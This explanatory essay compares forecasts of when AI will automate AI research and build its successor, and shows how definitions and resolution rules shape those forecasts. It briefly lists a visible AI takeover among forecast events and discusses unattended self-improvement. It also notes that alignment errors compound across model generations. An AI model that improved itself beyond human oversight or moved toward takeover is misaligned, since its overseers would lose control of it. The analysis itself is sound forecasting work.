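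Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected it to come somewhat later because they thought growth in chips and staff would slow. A July update raised the 65% to about 75%, which by the same simple arithmetic gives roughly August 2027 to late 2028.

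The group has also changed the event it forecasts. In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts an "automated coder", which arrives when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

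In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focused on the superhuman AI researcher in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now define its arrival roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the same event a 50% chance before 2029, so he had changed his mind by November. The move from "mid-2028" in April to "2027" in November was larger than it looks, because the November forecast is for a harder event.

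Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled. They put AI's own contribution at 1.7 times the old pace. Even their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance for November. Several extrapolations from there gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. These results are not independent, because several start from METR's uncertain estimate. Other methods use Anthropic's own figures, such as staff estimates of labour uplift and the share of research that AI handles. Patel cites one such figure, that Claude "led" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

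In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes "parity" from "full automation". Parity means that a company would do better to dismiss everyone in AI research than to return to the AI of 2020. Full automation means that dismissing them would slow the work by only about 5%. Suppose people with 2020's AI make progress at a pace of 1, today's AI alone at 2, and people with today's AI at 4. The company has passed parity, but dismissing its staff would still halve its pace.

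Several other forecasts concern AI that surpasses people in much more than AI research. In a November debate on Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, suggests a date for a narrower event. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives his own odds for the superhuman AI researcher.

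| Forecast | Event | Date and probability | Closest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor | 30% by end of 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | Unattended successor training; lab-level research in some wordings |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | Target of March 2028 | Research execution |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Automated coding, then superintelligence | 2027 most likely year, medians later | From research execution to beyond all six |
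| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown | Lab-level research and beyond |
| The same | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Broader than all six |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | Lab-level research and beyond |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Parity in AI research | 30% by end of 2028, median early 2031 | Close to lab-level research |
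| The same | Full automation of AI research | About 26% by end of 2028 | Lab-level research |
| Cotra, quoted by Redwood Research | Parity in AI research | Median early 2030 | Close to lab-level research |
| METR's pilot study | AI matches researchers on months-long projects | Possibly in under ten years, if trends hold | Research execution |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI equals the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years | Lab-level research |
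| The same | AI equals the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Broader than all six |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Explosion produces AI better than any human expert | 20% before 2029 | Broader than all six |
| The same | Full automation | Median 2040 | Broader than all six |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, June 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it comes this century | Broader than all six |

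Clark's is the only forecast in the table that describes an AI training its successor unattended, and none is specifically about community-level research. Cotra also wrote in November that if AI's acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is her own opinion, not METR's.

### How one opinion becomes three numbers

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of unattended successor training by some date. If that happens, she gives a 50% chance of lab-level research by the same date. If both happen, she gives a 40% chance of community-level research. Her chances for reaching each form in this order are then

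- unattended successor training: 70%
- lab-level research as well: 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%
- community-level research as well: 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 14%

A newspaper could truthfully report either that the first forecaster thinks AI will probably build its successor or that she thinks this is very unlikely. A second forecaster might doubt that AI can complete a long training run alone, but think that any AI able to do so could do nearly everything else.

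| | Unattended successor training | Lab-level research as well | Community-level research as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 70% | 35% | 14% |
| Second forecaster (40%, then 90%, then 90%) | 40% | 36% | 32% |

The first forecaster looks far more optimistic about AI than the other in the first column. The two forecasters agree in the second column, and the other looks more optimistic in the third. Asking them about only one form would hide most of their disagreement.

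The multiplication counts only cases in which the forms arrive in order. If the first forecaster also gives lab-level research a 10% chance in cases where unattended training has not arrived, her total rises by 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percentage points, to 38%.

### Which disagreements are real

Clark's 60% by the end of 2028 is about twice Greenblatt's figures for the same date, but it is unclear from Clark's essay whether he means unattended training or lab-level research. If he means lab-level research, the two disagree by that much. If he means unattended training, and thinks lab-level research would follow by then in half of those cases, his figure for lab-level research would be 30%, and they would hardly disagree.

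Erdil disagrees with Lifland's group about nearly the same event, the arrival of AI that is better than the best human experts. Erdil gives it a 20% chance before 2029, while the group gives it 35–65% a year earlier. Mowshowitz uses the group's term, the superhuman AI researcher, and disagrees with the group only mildly, putting the chance that it arrives in 2027 not far below 50%.

The panel's dates are harder to reconcile with Patel's. The panel's medians are at least 17 years later than Patel's date, even though it considered AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals, a lower bar than matching the best experts in every field. AI should reach a lower bar sooner, so the difference in definitions makes the disagreement larger. Some of the gap may arise because the panel answered before OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture and months before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

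How broadly an event is defined can change one person's forecast by years. Greenblatt's median for parity in AI research is early 2031. His median for parity in everything needed to improve AI and win wars, including mining and manufacturing, is late 2034. Cotra's median is early 2030 for AI research and mid-2032 for a similar broader event that doesn't include winning wars. The two differ by about a year on AI research, but each puts the broader event more than two years later.

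The gap between two medians can still exaggerate the wait between events. Suppose the wait for a first event and the wait from the first to a second are each equally likely to last 1, 2 or 9 years. Each wait has a median of 2 years. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, so the median time to the second event is 10 years. Subtracting the medians gives a gap of 8 years, although the median wait between the events is only 2. Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and for AI that dominates top experts are about 3.5 years apart, but if parity comes before 2035, he expects a median wait of about 1.75 years.

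Mowshowitz lists other events whose dates people try to predict, including AI's impact on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible AI takeover, and everyone's death. These forecasts depend on how people respond as well as on how quickly AI improves, so they can differ even when forecasters agree about AI research.

### Why experts read the same evidence differently

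More evidence may not bring forecasters together. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed workshop with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong views formed two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds:

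1. Explosion. AI does more and more of the work, and the gains compound from a 20% productivity boost to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times. Faster progress soon overcomes each bottleneck.
2. Fizzle. AI also takes over more of the work, but each round of research yields too little to keep capabilities growing.
3. Amdahl's law. AI automates tasks such as coding and running experiments, while tasks it cannot do set the overall pace.
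4. Expanding pie. Whenever AI takes over old tasks, further progress requires new kinds of human contribution. Progress may be very fast, but people stay central.

All four can begin in much the same way, with AI doing more of the work and researchers getting more done. Anthropic's doubled pace could be the start of an explosion or the gain from automating the easy tasks before the hard ones limit progress.

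Each group could also explain away evidence against its view. At the time of the workshop, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software tools and predict quick improvement. When AI automated more research tasks, people who expected slow progress could answer that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Such explanations are often reasonable, but someone who can always find one never has to change their forecast.

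Toner and colleagues suggest tracking AI's progress up four levels of research skill: engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warned that evidence about these might appear only shortly before full automation. How quickly AI moves up the lower levels could give an earlier hint. Another sign would be whether human researchers keep moving into new kinds of work, as the expanding-pie picture predicts.

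Participants also disagreed about how useful an automated AI researcher would be outside AI. Some thought it obvious that such a system would have broad abilities. Others expected it to need costly data and a lot of trial and error in every new field. Which view is right affects how long it should take to get from AI that can do lab-level research to AI that can do every office job.

Some people have shortened their forecasts since the workshop. Patel moved from most of a decade to a few years, largely because of AI's results in mathematics, and Lifland's group revised its forecasts after METR's assessment. Mowshowitz thinks many of these changes came months late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace.

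### Rules that are easier to satisfy than they sound

Forecasting sites try to prevent arguments about meaning by defining in advance what counts. Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles* has a seemingly strict rule. A single AI system must identify changes to its own training, architecture or inference pipeline, make them, and gain at least 5% on a standard benchmark. It must do this three times in a row, without human intervention in between or a human-written menu of changes. Someone independent must verify the result. In March 2026, the market's probability of this happening before October 2028 was 44%.

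The weak point is the term "inference pipeline", which can include the prompts and tools around a model. An agent could satisfy this part of the rule by rewriting its scaffold, without changing any weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine had already made much larger gains this way in 2025, so on a generous reading it met most of the rule before the market gave those odds. The rule also allows small gains, since three gains of 5% raise a score of 40% to about 46%. It does not require a second benchmark to show that the improvement is general, or require the third cycle to be easier or faster than the first.

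A question on Metaculus, another forecasting site, has a rule that sounds even more recursive. An AI system must be able to build a general-purpose programming system, which must in turn be able to write a speech-transcription system from scratch. To train a transcription system, a current coding model can download public recordings and write a short standard script. It could set up training for a coding model in much the same way if someone paid for the chips. Both systems would be worse than existing ones, but the rule allows that.

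Some forecasters may take "from scratch" to mean a newly invented architecture, which would make the event much harder to achieve. Forecasters could therefore enter very different dates even if they agree about what AI can do. Carrying out a known design requires much less than finding a better one, so a system able to design others to a specification could not necessarily design better versions of itself. According to the question's background text, it presumably could.

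A related question, Metaculus' *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016), resolved in July 2021. The community's median forecast had been November 2026, with only a 25% chance of resolution before late March 2023. An early resolution can come from fast progress, resolution criteria that were easier to meet than the title implied, or both.

An exception can also make a demanding definition easier to meet. *When will AI be better than humans at AI research?* requires AI to do everything a current researcher does, including proposing ideas and discussing them with colleagues. But one speciality is enough, so an AI that surpassed people only at interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, would count even if it could not train a successor. *AI for AI 1* (2024) asks about "intern-level" engineering, which includes trying hyperparameters and plotting training results but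 does not require new algorithms or serious performance optimisation. OpenAI sets a higher bar for its research intern, which should be able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

Other rules depend on what a company discloses. *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* resolves according to OpenAI's own report on AI self-improvement. A forecaster must therefore predict both what OpenAI's models will be able to do and how OpenAI will judge and report them.

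### What a well-posed question must fix

A question about AI building its successor should set a minimum size for the successor. Clark expected a demonstration with a smaller model within a year or two, but thought frontier models might be harder because they cost much more and depend on many people's work. Without a minimum, a model the size of nanochat would count. The minimum could be a tenth of the computation used for the best public model of the time.

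A forecast should also list what people may do. They will presumably supply electricity and replace broken chips. Choosing the data, rescuing a failed run or picking the best of ten finished models would be more significant help, because any of these could supply judgement that the AI lacks. One workable rule would let people stop the process at any time but count any change to its instructions, code or data as a failure.

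Forecasts also need a baseline for comparing AI with human researchers. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines full automation as AI advancing the field without human help at least about as fast as human labour would. This excludes an AI that works alone but takes ten years to do a year's research. A forecasting question must still specify the cost, the chips, and whether the human researchers also have AI tools. For lab-level research, the standard could be what the company's staff would achieve with the same chips and access to outside papers. For community-level research, the standard would have to include the ideas in those papers.

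Finally, the question should specify how many generations must improve, because some faults appear only after many generations. Clark gives the example of an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate. If the errors compound, its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500.

If an AI builds a model better than itself, that doesn't show the new model is also better at building its own successor. To test that, the original model and its successor could each build another model with the same chips and budget. If the successor's model is reliably better, the improvement has also made the successor better at building AI. At frontier scale, even one such comparison would require three full training runs, including the successor's own, and a company would have to repeat it to rule out luck.
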